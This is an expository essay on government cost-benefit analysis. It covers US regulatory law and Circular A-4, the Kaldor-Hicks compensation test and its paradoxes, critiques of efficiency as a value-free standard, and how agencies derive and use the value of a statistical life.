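A president can't use an executive order to change a statute, and Congress has given agencies very different instructions about costs. A few months after Reagan's order, in *American Textile Manufacturers Institute v. Donovan* (1981), the Supreme Court considered a limit on cotton dust, which causes lung disease in textile workers. Congress had told the Occupational Safety and Health Administration to protect workers "to the extent feasible". The Court held that the agency had to ask whether the industry could meet the limit, but did not have to show that the health gains were worth the money. In the Court's view, Congress had already weighed the costs against the benefits when it wrote the law.

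In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the EPA may not consider costs when it sets national limits on pollutants such as ozone and soot. The Clean Air Act requires the agency to set these limits at the level "requisite to protect the public health", with an adequate margin of safety. States may consider costs when they decide which sources must cut their emissions. To satisfy the executive order, the EPA still publishes a cost-benefit analysis of each new air standard, but declares that it did not use the results to set the standard.

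In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Court read another part of the same Act differently. Congress had told the EPA to regulate toxic emissions from power plants if it found regulation "appropriate and necessary". The EPA made that finding without considering cost, which it planned to consider later when setting the limits. It estimated that the rule would cost $9.6 billion a year. The benefits it could price from cutting toxic emissions were only $4 million to $6 million a year, but the same equipment would also remove soot, which raised the total to between $37 billion and $90 billion a year. The Court held, by five votes to four, that no agency could reasonably call a rule "appropriate" without giving some attention to cost. It did not require a formal analysis that put every effect in dollars, and it left open whether the benefits of reducing soot should count.

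Since 1996, Congress has required the EPA to determine whether the benefits of a proposed drinking-water limit justify its costs, and has allowed it to set a looser limit if they do not. The EPA must still ignore costs when it sets limits for ozone in the air.

### Circular A-4 and the return to 2003

The orders contain little detail on how to compare costs and benefits, so agencies rely on Circular A-4. The Office of Management and Budget issued it in September 2003, under President George W. Bush, drawing on its earlier published guidance.

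The Biden administration released a draft revision of the 2003 circular in April 2023 and the final version on 9 November. The main changes were a lower discount rate, optional weights for people's incomes, and more attention to effects outside the United States. A coalition of business groups had asked the government to withdraw the draft. In comments published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the groups asked for a revision limited to "objective, technical updates" with support from both parties. They used "objective" to mean free of disputed value judgments. But keeping the 2003 text also meant accepting value judgments, because it set a discount rate and counted every dollar equally whoever received it.

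One of the government's own reviewers was also uneasy about the weights. In *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, Cordes (2026) agreed that the circular needed updating but wanted agencies to report efficiency and distribution separately and let politicians balance them. Maass also wanted politicians to decide, but before the analysts began, so that the decision would affect the project's design.

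The new circular applied to proposed rules from 1 March 2024 and to most final rules only from 1 January 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (Febrizio, Hay and Xie, 2025). The Office of Management and Budget withdrew it and reinstated the 2003 text in February 2025, after President Trump signed Executive Order 14192 on 31 January.

Trump also added a test that did not weigh benefits against costs. Its two main demands, according to George Mason University's *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation, Executive Order 14192* (2025), were that agencies identify ten existing rules to eliminate for each new one and keep the total added cost of new rules in fiscal year 2025 below zero. A rule that cost $1 billion and brought $10 billion of benefits would easily pass Clinton's test, but under a cost target the government would still have to find $1 billion of savings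 elsewhere. Revell's *Trump admin maps out sweeping rollback of regulations* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the administration published a plan that targeted 702 rules and projected $1.5 trillion in cost savings.

Clinton's order still requires agencies to analyse major repeals, which gives opponents an analysis to check. The EPA projected net benefits from repealing vehicle emissions standards. Knowledge at Wharton's *The True Cost of Scrapping Vehicle Emissions Standards* (2026) describes an analysis that corrected the agency's assumptions and accounting errors and found a net loss of $670 billion.

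Trump has also widened OIRA's reach. In February 2025 he extended its review to independent agencies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, which earlier presidents had left out. He ended an exemption for most tax rules as well. The Treasury had based the exemption on a 1983 agreement with OIRA, according to *Applying the Regulatory Report Card to Tax Regulations* (2025).

Including tax rules has revived the argument over goals. The 2003 circular tells agencies to leave transfers out of the totals. Leiserson, in *Reforming regulation*, a proposal published in October 2026, objects that transfers are the whole purpose of many tax and benefit rules. In 2024 the Treasury announced measures against tax avoidance by large partnerships, and expected them to raise more than $100 billion over ten years. When the Trump administration moved to reverse one of them, its analysis found only one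 material economic effect, a $163 million saving in paperwork, and did not count the lost tax revenue. Leiserson estimates that rules about transfers made up roughly half of those subject to OIRA's review between 2002 and 2023, and wants to exempt them.

Defenders of the circular usually argue, as Maass's opponents did about dams, that regulators should maximise the total gain and that Congress can share it out through taxes and benefits. Lienke (2023), in *Justifying Redistributive Regulations*, replies that this makes no sense for rules that carry out those taxes and benefits. There is still a case for outside review of the Treasury's tax rules. Brookings' *How OIRA and Treasury can work together to improve tax regulation* suggests that OIRA's review could make the Treasury's choices more transparent, though it would also slow them down and require different analytical tools.

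Britain has recently moved further from a single test. The government revised the Treasury Green Book in February 2026, after regional leaders had complained for years that it steered investment towards London and the south-east. According to HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025 One year on* (2026), the new edition rules out thresholds for the benefit-cost ratio and lets officials use ratios only to compare different ways of meeting the same objectives. Officials must reject any option that doesn't meet those objectives, however large its net benefit. This is close to Maass's view that a benefit has meaning only in relation to an objective, although in Britain ministers set the objectives for each proposal and no legislature fixes the trade-offs between them. HM Treasury updated the book again on 28 October 2026 to change its approach to discounting.

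## Whether gains and losses can be added without a value judgment

A cost-benefit analyst adds the gains of a town behind a levee to the losses of the farmers downstream. Arthur Maass and his opponents disagreed about what else a government should consider, but both sides assumed that an economist could calculate this total. A generation earlier, economists had been much less sure. Adding one person's gain to another's loss seems to require a judgment about how much each person matters, and many economists wanted economics to be a science that made no such judgments.

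### Robbins and the Corn Laws

In the early twentieth century, most English economists believed that their theory supported taking money from the rich and giving it to the poor. The more money people have, the less they value another pound, so a pound should do more good in a poor household than in a rich one. Robbins (1932), a professor at the London School of Economics, disputed this argument in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*. He accepted that each person ranks the things they might buy, and that others can discover this ranking by asking or watching them. But if two economists disagreed about whether a man with £1,000 a year got more satisfaction from his income than a man with £2,000, asking the men would not settle it, because each might insist that he got more and neither could look into the other's mind. Robbins imagined a visitor from another civilisation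 who claimed that members of his caste got ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of a lower caste, and argued that no one could prove him wrong.

Robbins concluded that comparisons between people are "essentially normative", but he didn't want to abolish them. When Western democracies set taxes, they assume that people in similar circumstances get equal satisfaction from equal incomes. Robbins was happy to accept this as a convention and denied only that it was science. Scarantino, in *On the Role of Values in Economic Science*, separates this from another of Robbins's objections: even if an economist could prove that a policy raised total satisfaction, it would not follow that the government should adopt it.

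In 1938 the Oxford economist Roy Harrod used the repeal of the Corn Laws to show how much Robbins's argument ruled out. When Britain repealed these restrictions on imported grain in 1846, bread buyers gained and landowners lost. Economists had campaigned for repeal, but if nobody can weigh the buyers' gain against the landowners' loss, no economist can say that the country as a whole was better off. According to the encyclopedia article *Welfare Economics*, Harrod thought that saying so required treating everyone affected as equal in some sense. He found no flaw in Robbins's logic, as Banzhaf notes, but he regretted its implications.

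Robbins was less alarmed. His reply to Harrod, reprinted as *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1997), called the practical implications of their differences "very slender". He could be calm because, as Colander explains in *What Was "It" that Robbins Was Defining?*, he wanted economists to keep value judgments out of their science but to use them when advising on policy, which he regarded as a separate activity. On this view, an economist in 1846 could have recommended repeal by openly adding the judgment that a landowner's pound mattered no more than a labourer's. Other economists hoped to recommend it without making any value judgment.

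### The compensation test

Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, both former members of Robbins's circle at the London School of Economics, published their solution in 1939. Kaldor argued that repeal of the Corn Laws had raised the country's total income, so the government could have compensated the landowners in full for their losses and still left everyone else better off. In his view, an economist needed to show only that this was possible. Whether the landowners should actually be paid was, he wrote, "a political question" (quoted in *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law).

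Hicks (1939), in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, compared the problem to taking a temperature with a huge number of thermometers that all work on different principles. An economist can combine the readings only by weighting them, and Hicks pointed out that equal weights are "just one possible system of weights like the rest". The compensation test seems to need no weights, because it compares each person's position only with their own earlier position.

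To state the test exactly, let A be the present state of affairs and B the proposed one. Let F(B) be the set of all the distributions that the government could reach from B by moving goods or money between people. B passes the test if F(B) contains at least one distribution b such that

uᵢ(b) ≥ uᵢ(A) for every person i, and uᵢ(b) > uᵢ(A) for at least one person

Here uᵢ represents only how person i ranks the outcomes, so the test never compares one person's u with another's. If the government actually moved to b, the change would be a Pareto improvement, which is why economists also call this the "potential Pareto" test.

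Cost-benefit analysts use a version in money. For each person they estimate the compensating variation, CVᵢ. This is a gainer's willingness to pay for the change or, with a minus sign, a loser's willingness to accept it. The change passes if

Σ CVᵢ > 0

If a town would pay up to $12 million for a levee, and the people who bear its costs would accept $10 million in compensation, the net benefit is $2 million and the levee passes the cost-benefit test.

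The argument for treating this as a value-free verdict has three steps:

1. If a change passes the test, the government could use it to make everyone better off.
2. Whether anyone pays the compensation is a separate question.
3. So an economist can call the change an improvement without judging how gains and losses should be distributed.

### Two states that each beat the other

In 1941 Tibor Scitovsky showed that the third step does not follow from the first two. Even if a change could be used to make everyone better off, the change back may pass the same test, and the two changes can't both be improvements. An economy with two people, Ann and Ben, and two goods, sacks of wheat (x) and rolls of cloth (y), illustrates his point. Ann's utility is x + 2y, so she would swap two sacks for one roll. Ben's is 2x + y, so he would swap two rolls for one sack. State A has more wheat, and state B has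 more cloth.

| | Ann holds | Ben holds | Ann's utility | Ben's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 2 sacks | 1 roll | 2 | 1 |
| A's goods, shared differently | 1 roll | 2 sacks | 2 | 4 |
| State B | 1 sack | 2 rolls | 1 | 2 |
| B's goods, shared differently | 2 rolls | 1 sack | 4 | 2 |

Ann and Ben have 2 and 1 in situation A, and 1 and 2 in situation B, so a move from A to B hurts Ann and helps Ben. B passes the test against A because the government could share out B's goods to give them 4 and 2, which would make both better off than in A. But A also passes against B, because the government could share out A's goods to give them 2 and 4, which would make both better off than in B. Scitovsky called this kind of outcome an "absurd result".

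Ann and Ben each start with the good they like less, so both could gain from a swap without any change of state. A defender of the test cannot blame the contradiction on this waste, because it also arises when no such swap is available. Suppose that in state A, Ann has a sack and a roll and Ben has a sack, which gives Ann 3 and Ben 2. In state B, Ann has a roll and Ben has a sack and a roll, which gives Ann 2 and Ben 3. No swap within either state would help both of them. After a move to B, Ben could give Ann three-quarters of a roll, leaving her with 3.5 and himself with 2.25, and both would be better off than in A. After a move back to A, Ann could give Ben three-quarters of a sack, leaving her with 2.25 and him with 3.5, and both would be better off than in B.

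Neither state has more of both goods. Someone like Ben would prefer two sacks and a roll to a sack and two rolls, while someone like Ann would prefer the reverse. Which state has the larger output therefore depends on whose wants the goods will satisfy, and that is a question about distribution.

Scitovsky proposed a double test, in which a change counts as an improvement only if it passes and the change back fails. This removes the contradiction but leaves cases like the one above undecided. In 1950 Paul Samuelson objected that the double test still depends on how the goods are shared. Suppose the government chooses B's goods but gives Ann both rolls and half the sack, and leaves Ben the other half. Their utilities are now 4.5 and 1. A move to this position from the second version of A, where they had 3 and 2, passes the double test, because A's goods could never give Ann more than 4. Yet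 Ben has lost half his wheat, and the test was indecisive about these same goods when they were shared differently.

Samuelson thought one situation should count as better than another only if it came out ahead for every possible way of sharing the goods. Eckstein, in *A Survey of the Theory of Public Expenditure Criteria* (1961), thought this test would be extremely difficult to apply to real policies.

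### When the money adds up and the goods do not

Analysts usually add up sums of money rather than reshuffle goods on paper, and in 1974 Robin Boadway showed that a positive total doesn't guarantee that the gainers could compensate the losers. In the example of Ann and Ben again, there are now two sacks and two rolls in all. A policy changes only who has them, and nothing is wasted before or after. Before the policy, Ann has a sack and both rolls (utility 5) and Ben has a sack (utility 2). Afterwards, Ann has one roll (utility 2) and Ben has both sacks and a roll (utility 5).

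Suppose that after the policy a sack costs $2 and a roll $1, which matches the rate at which Ben would swap them. Ben's goods are worth $5, and he would need only $2, the price of a sack, to get back to his old utility of 2, so he gains $3. Ann's single roll is worth $1, and she would need $2.50, the price of two and a half rolls, to get back to her old utility of 5, so she loses $1.50. The sum is +$1.50, so the policy passes.

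But Ann can't buy two and a half rolls, because only two exist. Restoring her utility to 5 without leaving Ben worse off than he was at the start requires giving her both rolls and a sack, which puts them both back where they started. The $1.50 surplus exists only at prices that would change if Ben tried to pay Ann. Reversing the policy also produces a "gain" of $1.50, since a sack then costs $1 and a roll $2.

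Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson showed in 1990 that when society moves between two efficient states, the sum of compensating variations is never negative, and is usually positive if relative prices change. An analyst who relied on the sum alone could approve almost any transfer of wealth, and then approve its reversal.

This matters more in practice for large projects than for small ones. The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law explains that the contradictions disappear if relative prices stay the same, which cost-benefit analysts normally assume. That assumption is reasonable for a levee in one town, which will hardly affect the price of bread, but much less safe for a change on the scale of the Corn Laws, the case Kaldor wanted to settle. The results of Scitovsky and Boadway therefore weaken the compensation test as a definition of social improvement more than they weaken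 the everyday practice of adding up dollars for small projects.

### Compensation that nobody pays

The second step of the argument has a moral problem. If the town builds its levee and the people who lose $10 million get nothing, the fact that the town could have paid them doesn't help them. Banzhaf thinks an official who uses the test to make decisions in effect assumes that distribution doesn't matter, which is itself a value judgment.

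Hicks wrote that economic progress without compensation had "accumulated a roll of victims", enough to give sound policies a bad name. He didn't think governments should always compensate the losers, because whether to do so was a question of distribution with no generally acceptable answer. But he urged economists to consider each reform together with some scheme of compensation, and to approve it only after judging their combined effects. An agency that only checks whether net present value is positive does much less than Hicks asked.

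He also warned that compensation has costs of its own. Taxes discourage some work and investment, and collecting them costs money. Suppose 25 cents of every dollar taxed are lost this way. To deliver $10 million to the losers from the levee, the government would have to take about $13.3 million from the town, which gains only $12 million. The levee passes the test in theory, but no tax available to the government would leave everyone better off. Hicks expected economists to reject many reforms with small gains for this reason.

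Banzhaf points out that ignoring these costs has an odd consequence. Suppose a welfare programme takes $100 from the rich and, after the same losses, delivers $75 to the poor. Abolishing it would gain the rich $100 and cost the poor $75, so abolition passes the compensation test. But if the rich then tried to compensate the poor through the tax system, they would have to give up $100 to deliver $75, which would recreate the programme. The economist Arnold Harberger suggested comparing policies with the cheapest transfer a government could actually make. Banzhaf replies that this would still justify abolishing any fairly wasteful programme because a better one is possible, even if nobody sets it up.

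Paying every loser would not be neutral either because, as Eckstein observed, it would give special value to the distribution of income before the change. The owner of a factory that had always poisoned a river, for example, would have a claim to payment for stopping. Eckstein reported that by 1961 the most widely accepted view was that someone had to judge the redistribution separately, on openly ethical grounds. Ian Little had built this view into a two-part test, which requires a change to pass some form of the compensation test and also to redistribute income in a good way. Little's test therefore requires a view about distribution, which Kaldor had hoped to avoid.

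Defenders of the simpler test have two main replies. One is that gains and losses even out over the thousands of decisions a government makes, since someone who loses from a levee may gain from a road. Suppose each of 100 policies gives a person either a $30 gain or a $10 loss, with equal chances and independently of the others. On average the person ends up $1,000 ahead, and the chance of an overall loss is less than one in a million. Almost everyone would have reason to accept the test in advance, even though nobody pays compensation for any single policy.

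The reply holds only if the chances are independent and roughly equal. If people in one neighbourhood win only one time in ten, they lose $6 per policy on average and $600 over the whole series, and a longer series makes their loss more certain. A rule based on willingness to pay may produce this pattern, because people with the least money can offer the least for policies that would help them. Whether losses even out is a factual question about a government's record, which an analyst can't answer by examining one project.

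The other reply, which Maass's opponents made about dams, is that governments should choose the policies with the largest total gain and redistribute it by other means. This assumes that someone will redistribute the money, but a regulator usually has no power to do so, and a legislature may never consider it. Redistribution can also cost more than the alternative. If each dollar delivered through taxes costs taxpayers $1.33, a policy that delivers a dollar to the same people for $1.20 is a cheaper way to help them.

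### A rough guide to well-being

The American law professors Matthew Adler and Eric Posner abandoned the compensation test but still defended cost-benefit analysis. In *Rethinking cost-benefit analysis* (1999), they distinguished a moral standard, which defines a good decision, from a decision procedure, a practical way of finding one. Their standard is people's overall well-being. Cost-benefit analysis is only a procedure, so an occasional wrong answer does not discredit it, just as an occasional wrong diagnosis does not discredit a medical test.

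Adler and Posner compare procedures by adding the harm from bad decisions to the expense of running the procedure. Suppose one method costs $1 million per decision to run and its errors do $5 million of harm on average, while a more careful method costs $4 million and its errors do $3 million of harm. The first is better by this measure, because its total is $6 million rather than $7 million. They argue that the alternatives to cost-benefit analysis, such as requiring whatever safety measures an industry can feasibly adopt, will typically have a higher total.

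This holds only if agencies use the method correctly. Sums of money measure well-being poorly when a project affects people with very unequal wealth, when people know too little about its effects, or when they want things that do them no good. In such cases, Adler and Posner think agencies should either adjust the figures, for example by giving more weight to a poor person's dollar, or drop the method.

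The defence avoids Scitovsky's contradiction. If overall well-being is higher in B than in A, it can't also be higher in A than in B, though an analyst may misjudge which is higher. But the defence requires both judgments that Robbins excluded from science: that one person's well-being can be compared with another's, and that governments ought to promote the total. Adler is open about this. In an interview with Abrahamson and Jitendranath (2023), in *What Public Policy Can Be*, he described the pair's answer to the first point as "of course, we can make interpersonal comparisons". The economist David Friedman (2022) similarly argues that efficiency is a useful idea only for people who accept such comparisons, and he prefers Alfred Marshall's older approach because it makes its utilitarian basis explicit.

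Someone who accepts that comparisons are possible still needs a way to make them. *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, an essay defending them, uses a unit proposed by the economist Francis Edgeworth, the smallest increase in happiness that a person can notice. Robbins would have said that counting one person's smallest noticeable increase as equal to another's is a convention. The essay supports the unit with an axiom: if at least half of the people noticeably prefer a change, their preference should outweigh an opposite preference too slight for the rest to notice. Many people would accept this, but it is a principle about whose preferences should prevail, and no observation could establish it.

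The same gap makes it hard to check Adler and Posner's practical claim that cost-benefit analysis leads to fewer harmful decisions than its rivals, because doing so would require a separate measure of well-being. Adler has since moved on to social welfare functions, formulas that rank policies directly by the well-being of everyone affected, because he thinks they can track well-being better. He told Abrahamson and Jitendranath that the Kaldor-Hicks idea is still the standard in American government practice.

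### Efficiency as an ideology

Economists kept using the compensation test long after their own theorists had found it inconsistent. In *The Ideology of Efficiency*, Bromley (1990) tries to explain why. By ideology he means a profession's shared system of beliefs about what counts as good work, not propaganda. In his view, economists came to treat efficiency as an "objective truth rule", so showing that a policy was efficient seemed to prove scientifically that it was good. They were reluctant to give up the test because they thought they would also lose their claim to objectivity.

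Bromley's main target is Harberger, who compared economists to highway engineers. Engineers have professional standards for the thickness of a road but not for the beauty of the view, and Harberger thought economists likewise had shared standards for measuring efficiency but none for judging the distribution of income. Bromley replies that an engineer can design the road without deciding on the shrubs beside it, but an economist can't measure efficiency without relying on some distribution of income, because prices depend on who has money to spend. In Ann and Ben's economy, for example, a sack of wheat costs twice as much as a roll of cloth when Ben is richer, and half as much when Ann is.

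Bromley also objects to the idea that the present distribution must be acceptable because politicians would otherwise have changed it. He remarks that economists who say this trust politicians on no other subject. Agreement within a profession doesn't make a belief objective, since members of a religion also agree with each other.

These arguments refute the claim that efficiency is a neutral goal, but they don't show that it is a bad one. Someone could reasonably make the political judgment that agencies should pursue the largest total gain because they will do more damage if they have discretion over who gets what. Bromley proposes that analysts describe who gains and who loses, in terms those people would recognise, and leave the decision to politics. He believes analysts can do this objectively even though efficiency has no claim to objectivity. Eckstein had already noticed a difficulty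 with such advice. No analyst can list the effects on millions of people by name, and grouping them by income or region means deciding which differences matter.

### Whether facts and values come apart

Robbins, Kaldor and Bromley all relied on a fairly clear line between facts and values, but the philosopher Hilary Putnam denied that the line is sharp. In Banzhaf's account, Putnam pointed to words such as "courageous", which both describe and evaluate. Nobody can apply that word correctly without some idea of what makes an action brave rather than foolish. "Benefit" is a similar word, since no measurement could have settled whether the 1950 Green Book should count an afternoon beside a wild river as one. Banzhaf makes the same point about "improvement", which Kaldor needed for his conclusion.

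Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, argued that many value judgments depend on facts. People who welcome a rise in national income may change their minds when they learn who received it. Robbins had written that when people disagree about ends, "it is a case of thy blood or mine", unless they agree to live and let live. If Sen is right, people who disagree about ends can often keep reasoning, because some of their disagreement rests on beliefs that evidence could change. Banzhaf adds that Robbins based his economics on introspection, and that people who introspect find preferences about fairness as well as about bread. Robbins left the preferences about fairness out of his science without giving a factual reason.

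The height of a flood is still a matter of fact. Putnam distinguished facts from values, and thought only that many statements contain both. An economist who wants to keep to the facts can say in plainer words, "The town would pay up to $12 million, and the people who lose would accept $10 million." Supporters and opponents of the levee can both check that statement. But to conclude from it that the levee should be built, a government must also judge that a dollar of willingness to pay should count the same whoever offers it, and that the losers can fairly go uncompensated.

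## How governments price the risk of death

Avoided deaths make up most of the benefits of major new American regulations, so the value analysts put on them often decides the result of the analysis. Analysts use the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of death, divided by the size of that reduction. Viscusi (2015) calls it the most influential economic parameter in evaluating government regulations in *Pricing Lives for Corporate and Governmental Risk Decisions*. The idea goes back to an analysis of nuclear bombing that did not count deaths.

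### Aircrews at RAND

In 1949, shortly after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, the US Air Force asked RAND to design a first strike. RAND's team compared more than 400,000 combinations of bombs and bombers to find the one that would do the most damage with a fixed amount of money and nuclear material. In 1950 it recommended sending large numbers of cheap, vulnerable propeller planes, many of them decoys, to overwhelm the Soviet defences. The calculation gave the crews' lives a weight of zero because the team saw no way to quantify them, according to *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life (VSL)* (Banzhaf 2013), a history based partly on RAND's archives.

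The Air Force's leaders, many of them former pilots, were furious. They also disliked the study because they wanted the newer turbojets and because RAND had assumed that the United States would get only one strike. But the study's omission of lives was the hardest fault to fix. In a memo that year, RAND economist Jack Hirshleifer wrote that training a man's replacement might cost $10,000, yet the Air Force might still prefer to lose $15,000 of equipment if that would save him. He thought, "cold-blooded as it may sound", that planners should value a life at the most the Air Force would give up to save it.

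Nobody knew what that limit was. In 1951 Hirshleifer and five colleagues suggested that RAND could show the Air Force the cheapest way to do the job at each level of casualties and let it choose, much as Arthur Maass later wanted Congress to choose between goals for dams. The choice would show how much the Air Force was willing to spend to save a life, and designers could use that figure from then on.

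For his 1963 Harvard thesis, Jack Carlson, a former fighter pilot, looked for the monetary value of a life implied by the Air Force's past decisions. The Air Force told pilots with a certain fault in their controls when to eject and when to try to land. These instructions saved some pilots but lost more aircraft, which implied that a pilot's life was worth at least $270,000 to the Air Force. Carlson also studied an escape capsule for the B-58 bomber, which the Air Force expected to cost $80 million to design. He added likely overruns and upkeep, assumed that the capsule would save one to three lives a year, and calculated a minimum value of between $1.17 million and $9 million per life. He thought the figures were high partly because some commanders had been pilots and identified with the crews, and partly because the equipment was good for morale.

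Carlson briefly considered what the pilots themselves would accept. They earned about $2,280 a year in extra pay for flying, and flying raised their yearly probability of death by between 0.00232 and 0.00464. Dividing the pay by the risk gives $491,000 to $983,000 per life, but Carlson didn't calculate this. Banzhaf suggests Carlson saw two separate questions, because a pilot choosing a job faces only a risk, while the Air Force can expect a certain number of deaths.

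### Schelling's question

Thomas Schelling, who had supervised Carlson, combined the two in a 1968 essay. He asked what a lower probability of death is worth, and to whom, and left aside the worth of a human life as too "awesome" a question for economists. He answered that a lower risk is worth whatever the people who may die would pay for it. In his view, commanders and officials had no special authority on the matter, and he reminded his fellow analysts that, for all their detachment, they were mortal too.

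Suppose cleaner air cuts the yearly risk of death by 1 in 500,000 for each of a million people. The city can then expect two fewer deaths a year. If each person would pay $20 a year for the cut, the value of a statistical life is

VSL = willingness to pay ÷ cut in risk = $20 ÷ (1/500,000) = $10 million

Together, a million people would pay $20 million to avoid two deaths, which again comes to $10 million per death. Nobody in the city has said that a life is worth $10 million, and nobody would pay that much.

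Another economist, Gary Fromm, had suggested the same division in 1965, but he took the result to be the value of a human life. Schelling's term "statistical life" was vaguer, and Banzhaf thinks this helped it succeed. Officials needed a value for each life saved, economists could measure only what people would pay to reduce risks, and the new term seemed to cover both. It also settled the political question of whose willingness to trade money for lives should count. Carlson had used the Air Force's, and Schelling replaced it with that of the people at risk. Both choices were views about who should decide, and data on wages or ejector seats could not confirm either.

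### From lost earnings to wages

Before Schelling, courts and many economists valued a life by the future earnings lost if the person died, sometimes after subtracting what the person would have consumed. This method gives a retired person's life a value of zero, or a negative value if the analyst subtracts consumption. Lost earnings are still a sensible guide to what a family should receive after a wrongful death, as *The global COVID-19 mortality cost report card* explains, but they leave out the loss to the person who dies.

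American agencies changed methods after a dispute in 1982. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration wanted employers to warn workers about hazardous chemicals. It considered the lives this would save too sacred to price, so it counted only the "cost of death", meaning lost earnings and medical bills. On that basis the rule's costs exceeded its benefits, and OIRA rejected it. The agency appealed to Vice President Bush, and Viscusi was brought in to settle the argument. He agreed with much of OIRA's criticism, but he valued each statistical life at $3 million, about ten times the price the agency had in effect set by counting only the cost of death. With that value, the rule's benefits exceeded its costs even on OIRA's other assumptions, and the Reagan administration approved it. Viscusi suspects that other agencies adopted the new method partly because a tenfold increase in benefits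 made their rules easier to defend.

Most American estimates come from wages. Adam Smith argued in 1776 that workers demand more pay for unpleasant or dangerous jobs, and some employers pay such a premium openly. The Philadelphia Zoo, for example, gave its elephant handlers an extra $1,000 a year. Usually economists have to infer the premium by comparing thousands of workers, with an equation such as

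wᵢ = a + b·pᵢ + c·Xᵢ + eᵢ

Here wᵢ is worker i's yearly pay and pᵢ is the yearly probability of dying on the job. Xᵢ stands for everything else the economist can measure that affects pay, such as schooling, experience and the type of work, and eᵢ is whatever remains unexplained. The economist finds the values of a, b and c that fit the data best. The number b is the extra pay that goes with extra risk when the other measured factors stay the same, so it is the value of a statistical life. If b is $9 million, which Viscusi gave as the average for the United States, a worker with the average risk of 1 in 25,000 earns $360 a year for bearing it. (Many economists use the logarithm of pay instead, and then multiply b by average pay.)

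Economists also use surveys and the prices people pay for safer cars. Britain relies mainly on surveys because estimates from its labour market have been unstable. Surveys can include retired people and ask about the exact risk a policy would reduce, but respondents don't have to pay anything.

### The figures agencies use

The US Department of Health and Human Services values a statistical life at $14.1 million, according to *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley 2026). The Department of Transportation uses $14.2 million, up from $9.1 million in 2012, mostly because prices and incomes have risen. The department's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) lists the figure for each year.

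EPA recommends valuing each death avoided at $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, updated to the year of the analysis. The Daily Beast's *Trump Goon Issues Jaw-Dropping Insult to Value of Human Life* (2026), which covers EPA's decision in January 2026 to stop pricing the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, puts the updated figure at about $11.7 million. EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation*, the agency's public explanation of its method, traces the value to 26 studies, 21 of them on wages and five based on surveys. Resources for the Future, a Washington research institute, notes that EPA has not re-estimated it since 1997. From 2004, EPA's air office used a value about 11% lower for its own rules, without outside scientific review. The agency later went back to the older number.

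The departments agree, but the estimates range widely. Kearsley also gives a low value of $6.6 million and a high one of $21.5 million. A rule that costs $1 billion and prevents 100 deaths has a net benefit of $410 million at the central value and a net loss of $340 million at the low one. The central value is the midpoint, rather than a best fit to the data, of a range taken from Lisa Robinson and James Hammitt's 2016 review of studies and adjusted for later changes in prices and pay.

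### How far to trust the estimates

Researchers might not submit studies with strange results, and journals might not publish them. Suppose four studies estimate the value of a statistical life at −$2 million, $2 million, $8 million and $12 million. Their average is $5 million, but if the two lowest are never published, the published average is $10 million. Viscusi found statistically significant publication bias, but his corrected estimates were still close to the values that agencies use. That is reassuring, although he had done much to build the literature he was correcting. Agencies can also introduce bias when they choose which studies to rely on.

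Wages can also be misleading evidence. *Risk without reward* (Dorman and Boden, 2023) rejects the claim that higher wages fully compensate workers for danger, calling it a myth. Workers may not know their risks. Suppose they would want $900 a year to accept a risk of 1 in 10,000, but believe the risk is half that. They will settle for about $450, and an economist who divides that by the true risk will get $4.5 million instead of $9 million. Workers who overestimate their risks produce the opposite error. A worker with no other job offer may get no premium at all, even if they know the exact danger and hate it.

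The estimate of b, the extra pay for risk, can be wrong if the equation leaves out something that affects pay and is related to risk. If dangerous jobs are also dirty and the data don't record dirt, b will include some of the pay for dirt. If the most skilled workers use their bargaining power to get jobs that are both safe and well paid, b will be too low. Better data on deaths at work have improved measures of risk, but they can't show what workers believed about the risk or which other jobs were available to them.

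Even an accurate estimate for workers may not suit the people a policy protects. According to Resources for the Future, many of those who benefit from EPA's rules are over 65, while wage studies leave out retired people, and many older studies also left out women. People may also fear a slow death from cancer more than a sudden accident. In 2010 EPA's economists argued that the evidence was strong enough to use a higher value for cancer. Viscusi found similar values for deaths at work from traffic accidents and from other causes, which supports using wage studies for road safety but not necessarily for air pollution.

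### From small risks to certain deaths

The value of a statistical life applies only to small changes in risk. Someone who would pay $20 to remove a 1 in 500,000 risk of death would not agree to die for $10 million, and most people could not pay $5 million to escape a coin toss between life and death, although the same rate implies both amounts. EPA says the measure is limited to small changes, and notes that its rules typically reduce a person's yearly risk by no more than 1 in 1,000.

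Critics reply that small risks to many people add up to actual deaths. Suppose the city relaxes its air standard. Each of the million residents saves $25 a year and faces an extra risk of death of 1 in 500,000, which they would accept for $20. Everyone expects to gain $5, so the change passes the compensation test by $5 million. But two residents would be expected to die as a result, and no payment could make up for that. If the city knew in advance who they were, it could not get their consent at any price, so critics ask why it should matter that nobody knows yet. Joanne Linnerooth discussed this problem in the 1980s in "Murdering Statistical Lives…?", as Banzhaf recounts.

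Defenders answer that the city has to decide before anyone knows who will die, when every resident would choose the lower bills. A city that refused would be overruling all of them for their own good. This reply is strong when everyone bears the same risk and shares the savings, but it fails when the people who live beside the chimney bear most of the risk and other people save most of the money.

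The same disagreement explains why governments often spend far more to rescue a known person than to protect unknown ones. Suppose $20 million could either rescue one trapped miner or build road barriers that would prevent four deaths. The barriers are clearly better if every death counts equally, and the four drivers are as real as the miner. But the miner faces almost certain death, and the value of a statistical life was never an estimate of what people would pay to avoid almost certain death. Schelling had excluded known individuals from his question at the start. A government can use his method to judge whether the barriers are worth $20 million, but it needs some further principle to choose between the barriers and the miner.

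### Why richer people have higher values

People with more money will pay more for safety. Estimates for American workers suggest that when income rises by 10%, the value of a statistical life rises by between 5% and somewhat more than 10%. The value is also lower in poorer countries such as India than in the United States. An analyst who followed willingness to pay strictly would therefore count a rich person's death as a greater loss than a poor person's.

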